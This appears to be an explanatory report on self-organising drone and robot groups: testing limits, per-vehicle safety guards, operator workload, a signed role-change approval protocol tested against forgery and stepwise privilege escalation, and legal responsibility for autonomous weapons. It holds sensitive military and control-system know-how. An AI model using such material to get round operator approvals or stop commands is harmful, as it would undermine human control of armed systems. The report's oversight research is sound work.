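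### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose each of five vehicles can hold any of three roles, any of the five can lead, and the radio link between each pair is either working or broken. There are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign the roles, 5 possible leaders and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states of the ten links, for a total of 1,244,160 combinations. Testing each one for ten minutes would take almost 24 years without a break.

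For ten vehicles, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations. A simulator that ran a million missions a second would need more than 600,000 years to test them all.

Testers can leave out or merge a large share of the cases, because many combinations are impossible (C cannot fly) or equivalent (swapping A and B makes no difference if they are identical). But the count doesn't include battery levels, weather, or the order and timing of events. A fault might appear only if the leader crashes in the half-second between taking B off one job and giving it another.

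Testers therefore have to work with samples, and they need a large one to show that failures are rare. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a group fails in less than 1 per cent of its missions, they need about 300 independent missions in a row without a failure. To show with the same confidence that a drone crashes out of control less than once in 10 million flight hours, they would need about 30 million hours without such a crash, which would take a single aircraft more than 3,400 years.

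The main official guidance in the United States, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), acknowledges that testing will be incomplete. It warns that software whose workings testers cannot inspect will perform unpredictably in scenarios they have not tried, and that requirements are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. "The group shall keep working after a loss" is a requirement of that kind. Testers could check a more specific one, for example that after any single loss another vehicle takes over the relay job within ten seconds, with up to 40 per cent of messages lost.

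The guidebook recommends adversarial tests, testing throughout development, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking each safety claim to its evidence. It is written mainly for government test teams and is not a directive.

Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, go further. In discussing a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems, they describe comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many such systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its test office, calls such testing only "challenging". For groups whose members can change roles and leaders, the number of possible combinations supports the stronger wording, even if the software contains no AI.

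### Limits that each machine enforces

Engineers do not need to predict every assignment if each vehicle can reject dangerous commands. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a small program on the vehicle checks commands during the mission and overrides any that break a fixed rule. The rules might require the vehicle to stay out of closed zones, keep enough battery to get home and avoid other vehicles. The same rules apply whatever the vehicle's role and whichever machine leads, so engineers can test them on one vehicle without going through a million states of the group.

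*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller protects a complex one. The collision check that Phillips and colleagues tested outdoors is a variation of this architecture for groups of robots.

1. Every half-second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds. The box allows for errors in its position and speed.
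2. The drone broadcasts the box to the others.
3. A drone that receives a box overlapping its own brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

The ground station imitated a fault in the group's control software by ordering the drones to fly to the same point. The check detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. It did not need to identify what was wrong with the order. But the drones made only six flights as a full group of eight, so the 140 attempts were not independent tests.

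Phillips and colleagues calculate that a drone that loses 40 per cent of its messages has a 99 per cent chance of receiving at least one of five in a row, since 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99. This formula applies when each loss is independent of the last. Lott and Honary also simulated losses that come in bursts. If bursts were as persistent as theirs and the overall loss rate were still 40 per cent, a lost message would be followed by another loss 88 per cent of the time. The chance of missing all five would then be 0.4 × 0.88⁴ = 0.24, and the chance of receiving at least one would fall to 76 per cent. Messages can also arrive late. In the second round of flights, the slowest took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds, which used up much of a four-second forecast.

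The program that enforces the limits can also have faults. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* notes that a software guard can be attacked like any other software, so its design places the final safeguard outside the digital system. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework* puts the guard on separate hardware so that it can still act if the coordination software freezes. This guard is designed to slow a drone with a failing motor or a weak battery, land it when satellite positioning becomes too poor, and send it home when it loses contact with the group. According to a mathematical model, the guard must catch more than 99.91 per cent of the faults that threaten safe flight to meet the crash limit. The researchers have not built the hardware.

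A rule that is sensible for one drone can end the mission when every drone follows it. If jamming cuts every link, each drone correctly flies home, and none is left to search for the patrol. An opponent could therefore stop the search without damaging any aircraft. Designers could instead let the drones finish their current strips before returning, provided that each has enough battery and a reliable position estimate.

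Checks on individual machines can also miss a failure of the whole group, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), which adds a monitor for the mission. In the rescue group, A, B and D could all stay within their limits while strip 5 went unsearched. If the report on that strip has not arrived, the operator's screen should show the strip as unknown, because a blank or a green tick could lead the operator to call off the search.

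## Can one person keep control of a group that reorganises itself?

A single operator can run a group only if the vehicles need help less often than the operator can give it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once. A common estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat neglect time as a measure of the robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring the robot back to that level. If a search aircraft works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, one operator can handle an estimated 60/15 + 1 = 5 aircraft. The operator helps one aircraft while the other four work, then moves on to the next.

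Each aircraft needs 15 seconds of help in every 75, so five aircraft take up all of the operator's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three aircraft would keep this operator busy for 60 per cent of the time and four for 80 per cent, so by that standard the limit is three.

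### When several machines need help at once

The estimate also assumes that the aircraft take turns. If all five need help at the same moment, the last one waits a full minute before the operator gets to it. An aircraft may wait even longer if the operator doesn't notice that it has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

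An average wait of 15 seconds reduces the estimate for the search aircraft from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with a simulation in which one person supervised four identical aircraft on separate tasks. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and most of the delay came from operators failing to notice problems. In a highly automated version, where people stepped in only for exceptions, the cut was still 36 per cent. Automation can shorten the queue of requests, but people may pay less attention when they have little to do.

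The vehicles in the rescue group depend on each other, unlike those four aircraft. If D stops relaying, A, B and C may all lose contact. Software that gives the relay job to another vehicle can restore contact before the operator has to act. If the software fails, several vehicles will need help at once, which is the case the simple formula handles worst.

How many robots one person can handle also depends on how long that person trusts them to work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who checks each aircraft after 20 seconds, although it could have worked alone for 60, can handle only two by the simple formula. Perkins and colleagues found in a study that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

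*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, reports that the largest useful team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate in its mathematical analysis and simulations. Extra robots can get more work done without taking more of the operator's time, even if some of them have to wait. The robots covered much less ground when the operator helped them first come, first served than under a better rule. A wheeled robot can wait with little harm, but an aircraft uses up its battery while it waits.

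All these estimates are hard to apply to a group that divides the work itself. According to *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), the older models cover only operators who deal with one robot at a time. An operator who can use one order to send thirty aircraft to search a town might manage far more than five.

### One person and a hundred robots

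DARPA tried this with real vehicles in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held exercises at US Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

Two people took turns as operator, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. They gave the vehicles tasks such as surveying the outside of a building. Operators could choose the vehicles for a task themselves or let a central program pick nearby ones with the right equipment. They could also launch parts of a plan prepared before the mission, each of which sent out many vehicles at once. When an aircraft's battery ran low, another could automatically take its place.

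Sensors recorded the operator's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over twelve shifts, about 3 per cent of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range.

The overloads came in bursts. On the day important visitors watched, the team had 91 real vehicles ready and tried to keep as many as possible moving. In the 35 minutes before most of the visitors left, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with less than 5 per cent during the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise lasted four and a quarter minutes and happened while an operator was trying to issue orders during persistent network trouble. A low average is not very reassuring, because an operator is most likely to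 be overloaded when something has gone wrong.

#### What the number leaves out

Both operators had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so the results are weak evidence of how a newly trained soldier would cope. The workload scores also have weaknesses. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they estimated visual workload with a model, although the job depended heavily on sight. The noise meter kept failing, and the microphone data were missing for several shifts. The researchers had trained the workload algorithm on people supervising a single simulated aircraft.

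Some of the hundred vehicles were simulated. On the visitors' day, the team added 30 simulated vehicles after the visitors had left, and the operator deployed 103 different vehicles. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with no real vehicles.

The operator also had help from people who watched for safety in the field, changed batteries and ran the central program. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles, including a commander who planned the mission, an operator, and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. One person may be able to direct a hundred vehicles, but the army would still need others to keep them running.

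#### Trusting the allocation

One operator reported afterwards feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles. The software treated real and simulated aircraft alike, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the operator had to pick out simulated aircraft one at a time. Both operators said that choosing individual vehicles raised their workload, and one called it tedious and prone to error.

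Automatic task allocation is a large part of what makes a hundred vehicles manageable. An operator who stops trusting it has to assign tasks by hand, probably when the group is already in trouble.

On the last shift, the two operators split the town between them. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder, partly because it was not always clear whose orders had caused an event near the boundary. Software that reassigns jobs can create the same difficulty. If B leaves its strip, the operator needs to know whether the software moved it, a colleague moved it, or B has a fault.

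### Would the operator notice a new leader?

Adams and colleagues measured how hard the operators worked, not how quickly they noticed changes. Their system also had a fixed central program, so no vehicle took over as leader during a mission.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a simpler kind of change in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer then named its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. The swarms had 4 to 20 drones in one study and 8 to 24 in the other, and the size could change from one clip to the next.

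Changing the swarm's size by two or four drones had little consistent effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate after an increase of eight and more accurate after a decrease of eight. After a small decrease, people tended to rate a clip as at least as demanding as when the size had stayed the same, as if the effort of watching the larger swarm had not worn off. After a small increase, they tended to rate it as no more demanding. These differences in ratings disappeared when the change was larger.

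Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change makes people start afresh mentally. This guess needs further testing, because one version of their hypothesis predicted that bigger changes would affect workload more. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, with no mission to run. The researchers point out that software could often report a lost drone automatically.

The experiment suggests that watching the map is a poor way to keep track of a group. A change of leader should be harder to see than a missing drone, because no drone has to disappear from the map. When D takes over from E, D can keep circling as before, and only the source of the orders changes.

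The software has to tell the operator when roles or the commander change. The OFFSET interface already used synthetic speech to report failed orders, and a similar voice could say "D now leads, E silent for ten seconds". The screen could also show each vehicle's role, when it last changed, and whether a person or the software changed it. But if the software announced every change, a busy group would produce so many messages that the operator would soon stop listening, so the software needs a rule for choosing which changes to announce.

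### Which changes need approval?

The protocol that Qin and colleagues published in July 2026 requires the operator's approval if a robot's new role would let it do something that its current role does not. Before the mission, the operator signs a list of the roles and the actions each one permits. Every robot holds the list, so it can check whether a proposed change needs approval without contacting the operator or another robot.

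| Change of role | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To a less powerful role, which permits only some of the same actions | A quorum of the group | C stops carrying supplies and only observes |
| To a more powerful role, within limits the operator set in advance | The operator's countersignature | C goes back to carrying a light load |
| To a role the operator has reserved, or any change not covered above | A separate certificate from the operator | In a hospital, a robot starts delivering medication |

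Suppose C's battery is running low and C has to give up carrying.

1. The battery sensor signs its reading. C attaches the reading to a request to become an observer, and signs the request.
2. Every other machine checks the signatures, and checks that an observer may do nothing that a carrier may not.
3. Each machine that accepts the request records it and sends back a signed acknowledgement.
4. C changes role once it has acknowledgements from a quorum.

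If C later asks to carry a light load again, the other machines check that the request is within the operator's limits. C then needs the operator's countersignature before it can change role. For a reserved role, the operator examines each case and issues or refuses a certificate.

#### How many machines must agree?

In a group of N machines, the protocol tolerates up to f faulty ones, where f is (N − 1)/3 rounded down. It uses the larger quorum that allows for Byzantine faults, which is (N + f + 1)/2 rounded up. A group of 4 machines therefore tolerates 1 faulty machine and needs a quorum of 3, while a group of 10 tolerates 3 and needs a quorum of 7.

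N is the number of machines on the operator's signed list, and it doesn't change when a machine crashes. The rescue group has five machines, so its quorum is four. If E has crashed and B is behind the ridge, only A, C and D are in contact, so C cannot get its move to a weaker role approved. C can still carry nothing, but the group's records will continue to list it as a carrier.

#### Sideways moves

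The rule works less well for roles that differ in kind. A scout may photograph the ground and a relay may pass on messages, so neither role's permitted actions include all of the other's. Qin and colleagues require a certificate from the operator for changes between such roles. The group would therefore need its strictest form of approval for a routine change, such as B switching from scouting to relaying when D's battery runs low.

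A designer could avoid this by defining one role that permits both scouting and relaying. B could then switch between the two without changing role. But every aircraft with that role would hold both sets of permissions, even when it needed only one.

#### Limits that add up

An operator who approves many small increases may not notice how large they have become together. The protocol prevents this by measuring every increase from a baseline, which is a role that the operator has set as the starting point. A robot may take a new role only if

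Δ(baseline role, new role) ≤ B

where Δ is how far the new role goes beyond the baseline in some respect, such as the weight it may carry, and B is the limit for that respect.

Suppose C's baseline role allows 10 kilograms and B is 5. C may move to a role that allows 14. A later request for a role that allows 18 fails, because 18 is 8 above the baseline. If the increase were measured from C's current role, it would be 4 and the request would pass. C also cannot get round the limit by first moving to a weaker role, because the baseline stays at 10 until the operator signs a new one.

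However, each limit applies separately, so a role can be at the limit for weight, battery use and risk at once and still pass. The formula also covers only one aircraft at a time, so every aircraft in the group could be at its limit together. An operator might accept one aircraft in that state but not ten.

Qin and colleagues tested the protocol against four kinds of attack, with 7,500 attempts at each:

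- moving to a weaker role and then back up to a stronger one;
- adding up many small increases;
- forging the operator's signature;
- giving a false reason, signed by something other than the proper sensor.

The protocol rejected every attempt. Its rules exclude these attacks by design, so this mainly confirms that the program follows the rules. A version that checked only for the operator's signature stopped the forgeries but let through every attempt of the other three kinds, so a genuine signature is not enough protection by itself.

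#### How often does a person decide?

The operator can sign an allowance in advance for requests for more power. The software deducts each increase from the allowance until it runs out, so the operator does not look at most requests when they arrive. In the simulations, the allowance covered 70 to 72 per cent of these requests. Halving the allowance reduced the share to 40 per cent, and doubling it raised the share to 87 per cent.

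The protocol takes very little time. A move to a weaker role took a median of 6 milliseconds in a group of ten robots and 17.7 in a group of a hundred, compared with 2.1 and 4.8 without the quorum and the log. The estimate for ten robots was 12.5 milliseconds with slower processors and a less steady radio link. Qin and colleagues timed the signature checks on a real computer but simulated the network delays, and they used no physical robots.

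The exchange with the operator's workstation for a request that needs a live signature is assumed to take a median of 85 milliseconds, but a person needs far longer to read the request and think about it. Qin and colleagues expect each robot to change role at least once every ten seconds, which means at least one change a second in a group of ten. If one change in twenty needed a live decision, and each decision took 15 seconds, approvals would keep the operator busy 75 per cent of the time, which is above the 70 per cent at which performance suffers. The operator would then be likely to start approving requests without reading them.

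The rescue group might change roles only a few times an hour. At that rate, the operator could consider each request properly.

#### The audit log

Every approved change goes into a log, along with the sensor reading that prompted it, the robot's identity, its old and new roles, the time, the class of change and the signatures. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an entry that is later altered no longer matches its fingerprint. The operator periodically signs a summary of the whole log. An outside auditor can then check every entry against the operator's public key, even if the robots are lost. In the tests, the auditing program rejected a log in which a single byte had changed.

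Nobody can tell from the log whether a correctly signed reading was true. The test software also accepted re-sent copies of old signed messages and out-of-date readings. Anyone who steals the operator's key can approve anything.

An entry also doesn't include what was on the operator's screen or how long the operator looked at it. An auditor could establish that the operator approved C's new role, but not that the operator understood the request. A log that also stored the screen's contents and the viewing time would be more useful after an accident.

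### Does becoming leader add powers?

Qin and colleagues do not cover the choice of a lead machine, but their rule can be applied to it. D begins as a relay. If it becomes the leader and keeps relaying, it is also allowed to merge the others' reports and plan their routes. A relay is allowed to do neither, so the promotion adds powers and must involve the operator. If D has to stop relaying in order to lead, neither role includes all the powers of the other, and D needs a certificate.

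This would be a slow way to replace a crashed planner. The designer could instead give A, B and D permission to plan routes before the mission, on condition that only the elected leader uses it. An election would then change which machine plans without giving any machine a new permission. The weakness is that a faulty aircraft would already have that permission, so the others would have to rely on the election rules to ignore its orders.

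Route planning suits this arrangement because each vehicle can check a route against its own limits before following it. Reassigning roles and releasing C's supply run have larger consequences, so the designer could withhold both powers from a new leader until the operator approves. Meanwhile, D would continue the search and C would wait.

Comparing lists of permitted actions can also understate a leader's power. D might gain only one new action, sending routes, and use it to direct four vehicles. In a group of thirty, the same permission would let it direct twenty-nine others. A designer who wants the rule to reflect this has to treat the number of vehicles a machine may direct as a separate power with its own limit.

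The protocol has no way to remove an absent leader, because each robot proposes its own change of role. E cannot propose its own demotion if it has crashed, and it may not detect that it should if it is behind the ridge. The group still needs term numbers or leases to stop obeying E.

### When the operator cannot be reached

Armies want self-organising groups partly because radio links fail. But if D needs the operator's signature to become leader, and the jamming that cut off E has also cut off the operator, the group will stop just when it most needs to reorganise. Designers have three main answers to this problem, each with drawbacks.

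#### Approving in advance

The operator can sign some decisions before the link fails. For example, an order signed at launch might let D lead for 30 minutes if E falls silent. D could then reassign scouting and relaying but not release C. Qin and colleagues' allowance works similarly. Requests it covers still go through while the operator is out of contact, and the rest wait. They leave certificate expiry to standard practice, so a designer would have to add the 30-minute limit.

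The operator gives this approval without knowing what will have happened by the time D uses it, and cannot withdraw it while the link is down. If headquarters learns after ten minutes that a lorry has picked up the patrol, D may go on searching for another twenty. A shorter limit would reduce the waste, but it might expire when the group was close to finding the patrol.

If B and D both have permission to lead, a loss of contact that splits the group could also leave it with two commanders unless the order requires a quorum too. An allowance for extra powers has a similar weakness, because each side could use all of it unless the operator had divided it between them beforehand.

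#### Falling back to something safe

Under one policy that Qin and colleagues describe, the robot waits for the operator's answer until a deadline, after which the software refuses the request. The group can still allow the robot to fall back to a weaker role known to be safe.

This protects against unapproved actions by giving up part of the mission. C stays where it is, and the patrol goes without water.

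The vehicles' fallbacks also have to be coordinated. If D's fallback is to fly home, A and B lose their relay and may fall back too, although neither had a fault. D could instead keep relaying for as long as its battery allowed and let the scouts return first. The designer has to work out that order before the mission, and each vehicle must be able to follow it alone, since too few machines may be in contact to form a quorum.

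#### Stopping the group

A stop command lets the operator give approval more readily, because they can cut short a bad decision. But it also needs a working link, so it cannot replace approval when the operator is out of contact.

The exercise at Fort Campbell shows how one person can lose control of a group. On 17 November 2021, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, the operator launched a plan at 13:31, and older quadcopters began to fall almost immediately. Colleagues were urging the operator to bring the aircraft back. The interface had a command for this, but the interface was not receiving the vehicles' position and status data, and the operator could not issue orders until that was fixed. The operator began sending the return commands at 13:37.

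In that case the operator had a stop command and wanted to use it, but the command depended on the same software as everything else. A stop command would be more reliable if it went directly to each vehicle on a separate radio channel, rather than through the lead machine. It would also need to work when the map is blank. A second channel adds weight and cost, and an opponent can jam it too.

Vehicles can accept a stop command more readily than other orders, because it reduces what they are allowed to do. One valid signature should be enough, without a quorum. The vehicles still have to check the signature and reject repeats of old commands, or an opponent could record one stop command and use it to end every later mission. Each kind of vehicle also needs its own definition of "stop". A ground vehicle can brake and wait, but an aircraft has to hover, circle or land, and all of these can be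 dangerous over a road or with a weak battery.

The operator must also send the command to the whole group. If the operator stops only E, the other vehicles will detect that their leader is no longer transmitting, elect D and carry on with the mission.

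## Who is responsible for what the group does?

Most assignments in the search for the patrol involve no force. If D gives B the wrong strip or sends C down a flooded track, people may be harmed, and the army can investigate much as it would after any vehicle accident. Legal requirements are stricter once the software also affects which machine uses force and against what.

Suppose the army adds a sixth vehicle, F, an armed ground robot that escorts C. The operator approves the mission and F's role, which allows F to fire on armed vehicles that threaten the group. Civilians don't use C's track, so the danger to them looks small. Then E crashes and the operator's radio link fails. The others elect D, which recalculates the jobs and sends F ahead to guard a ford that C must cross. Farmers drive through that ford every evening. F's software mistakes a farmer's lorry for an armed vehicle and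 fires, killing two people.

The operator had approved the mission and F's firing rules, but not the move to the ford. D ordered the move but played no part in the decision to fire.

### When does a role choose a target?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the original five vehicles would fall outside it. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, because naming a model does not identify any particular tank.

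| What the operator does | What the software does | Who selects the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks one vehicle on the screen | Chooses which machine attacks it | The operator |
| Marks one particular formation | Decides the order and timing | The operator |
| Names a type of vehicle and an area | Finds a vehicle of that type and attacks it | The software |
| Makes a machine a guard, with rules for firing | Decides what meets the rules | The software |

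The directive treats the systems in the top two rows as semi-autonomous and those in the bottom two as autonomous weapon systems, which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

Choosing a machine to attack a target that a person has already picked is an ordinary allocation problem. But if nobody has picked a target, assigning the attack role is part of selecting one, because the machine's firing rules and position determine what it will find. D never identified the lorry, but it changed who was likely to be shot when it sent F to the ford. F's permitted actions stayed the same, so a check that only compares permissions would not have required a countersignature. A designer could prevent this by tying an armed role to a place and treating any move elsewhere as a new role.

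Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in July 2026, and argue that software which assigns targets to drones is itself an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without a person. On a narrower reading, reviewers might examine F's gun and camera but never the program that sends F to the ford. They also want to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a program that only assigns relays, if an attack later depended on one of its links. An article in Just Security argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", so the directive's definitions need tightening but not an overhaul.

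### Duties in attack

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It sets three basic duties:

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they can expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
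- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three duties. The duties already apply to autonomous weapons even without a dedicated treaty, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

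Article 57 of the protocol places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Directive 3000.09 similarly addresses the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. A program can calculate expected harm, but somebody has to decide how much harm a military advantage would justify. Legal duties also have to fall on someone who can understand them and be punished for ignoring them, and making the software more accurate would not meet either condition.

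The protocol doesn't fix when a person must check the target. The operator could reasonably judge before launch that C's track was clear of civilians and rely on that judgement for a short mission. But the judgement covered only the track, and D sent F to the ford, which nobody had assessed. If anyone breached the duty of precaution, it was probably by letting the group move an armed machine without a limit on where it could go.

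Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those without an attack. Planning C's route through a crowded market could therefore raise a legal question even if C carried only water.

### Why a lead machine cannot be a superior

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets the conditions for military commanders:

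1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly.
2. The commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it to the authorities.

D directed F, but the court can try only human beings. D also could not discipline F or report it to a prosecutor, and no one had given D military authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) governs the American national security agencies' use of AI. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a machine cannot join it by being elected by other machines.

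The doctrine doesn't connect the human commander to F either, because a superior is responsible under it for someone else's crime, and F cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, or that the operator did and the commander failed in the duties above. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a careless mistake about a lorry might not be enough. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Rome Statute, although command responsibility also exists in customary law.

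### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other issues.

It also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the operator intended F to stay beside C, a compliant design should have prevented F from firing at the ford without further input. But F could apply that limit only if somebody had entered it.

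Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, including operator-supervised ones that defend driverless vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. F might qualify while it escorts C. At the ford, F is out of contact and away from C, so calling it supervised or a defence for C would be much harder. The directive requires commanders of the regional and functional military commands to stop exempt weapons from operating outside their exemptions without approval. D could take F outside its exemption by reassigning it, and the directive has no specific rule for a machine that takes over as leader.

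The software would also need testing for its different "operating states". Changing how a system moves between those states may require new tests of the whole system, and a new rule for role changes could count as such a change. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

#### The missing update

The directive did not change in 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. On 5 June, the White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

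A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official, describing current practice, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select targets autonomously.

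### A Swedish drone and the meaning of control

A demonstration in Sweden in early 2026 shows how much judgments of responsibility depend on how the events are described. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the start-up Scaleout Systems used a low-cost weapon from BAE Systems Bofors. A person set the mission's parameters and pressed a button, and a pilot stood by in case something went wrong. The drone searched for about 200 seconds and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle first among the possible targets. It then flew there and dropped an explosive, all without needing a radio link. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

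The full headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (September 2026) adds that the drone relied on a "human-drawn map". Tom's Hardware mentions only "human-set parameters", which could include an area, a type of target or a time limit.

The parameters specified only a type of target, an armoured engineering vehicle, and the software picked the individual vehicle. By the American definitions, the drone was therefore an autonomous weapon system, even though the parameters, the button and the pilot could be cited as evidence of human control. It was probably an operator-supervised system as long as the pilot could intervene. If jamming had cut the pilot's link, the drone could have continued without supervision.

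This was a company demonstration, not a statement of Swedish policy, and it came before any NATO procurement order. But governments can use the same ambiguity. A state that says people control its weapons may mean that people choose each target, or only that they set the parameters within which software chooses, as people did for F.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a final report, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contained elements for a future instrument but left the instrument's legal form open. Tom's Hardware reports that the experts considered human judgement and control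 necessary to comply with the laws of war.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. The parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, rather than a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the states would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

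The positions remain far apart:

- The United States opposed binding rules. It has long preferred voluntary measures based on existing law.
- Russia also opposed them. Diplomats said its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), which lists Israel as another opponent.
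- China does not appear among the opponents in InfoCom's account. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons that are lethal, act without any human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve through learning. If a weapon must have all five features, F would escape the ban, because its operator can stop it while the link works.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. In 2021 it suggested limiting the remaining weapons to situations without civilians present, which would have ruled out the ford.
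- More than 100 states want a treaty, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian outlet. It counts Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol.

In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a large majority cannot override an objection. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol and accused some states of using the consensus rule as a weapon. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the convention.

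### Is nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. People are normally held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns from experience, its makers and operators may lose that control, and it would then be unjust to blame them for what it does.

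Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame and rejected them all. The programmers cannot foresee everything an autonomous machine will do, and may have warned the buyers about this. The commanding officer does not determine the machine's choice of target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

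The gap is narrower at the ford than this suggests. D may have used a fixed formula, in which case an engineer with the same inputs could reproduce its decision to move F. Matthias's argument applies better to F's software, if that software learned from examples to recognise armed vehicles. Even then, much depends on how precisely someone must be able to foresee an outcome to be responsible for it. A careful person could have predicted that a successor might send F somewhere with civilian traffic, though nobody could have predicted that F would shoot that particular lorry.

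#### The commander's share

One reply is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk. The human commander didn't have to foresee the lorry, only that D or another successor could move F while nobody was in contact. If the briefing made that clear and the commander still approved F without limiting it to the track, there is a strong case for blaming the commander.

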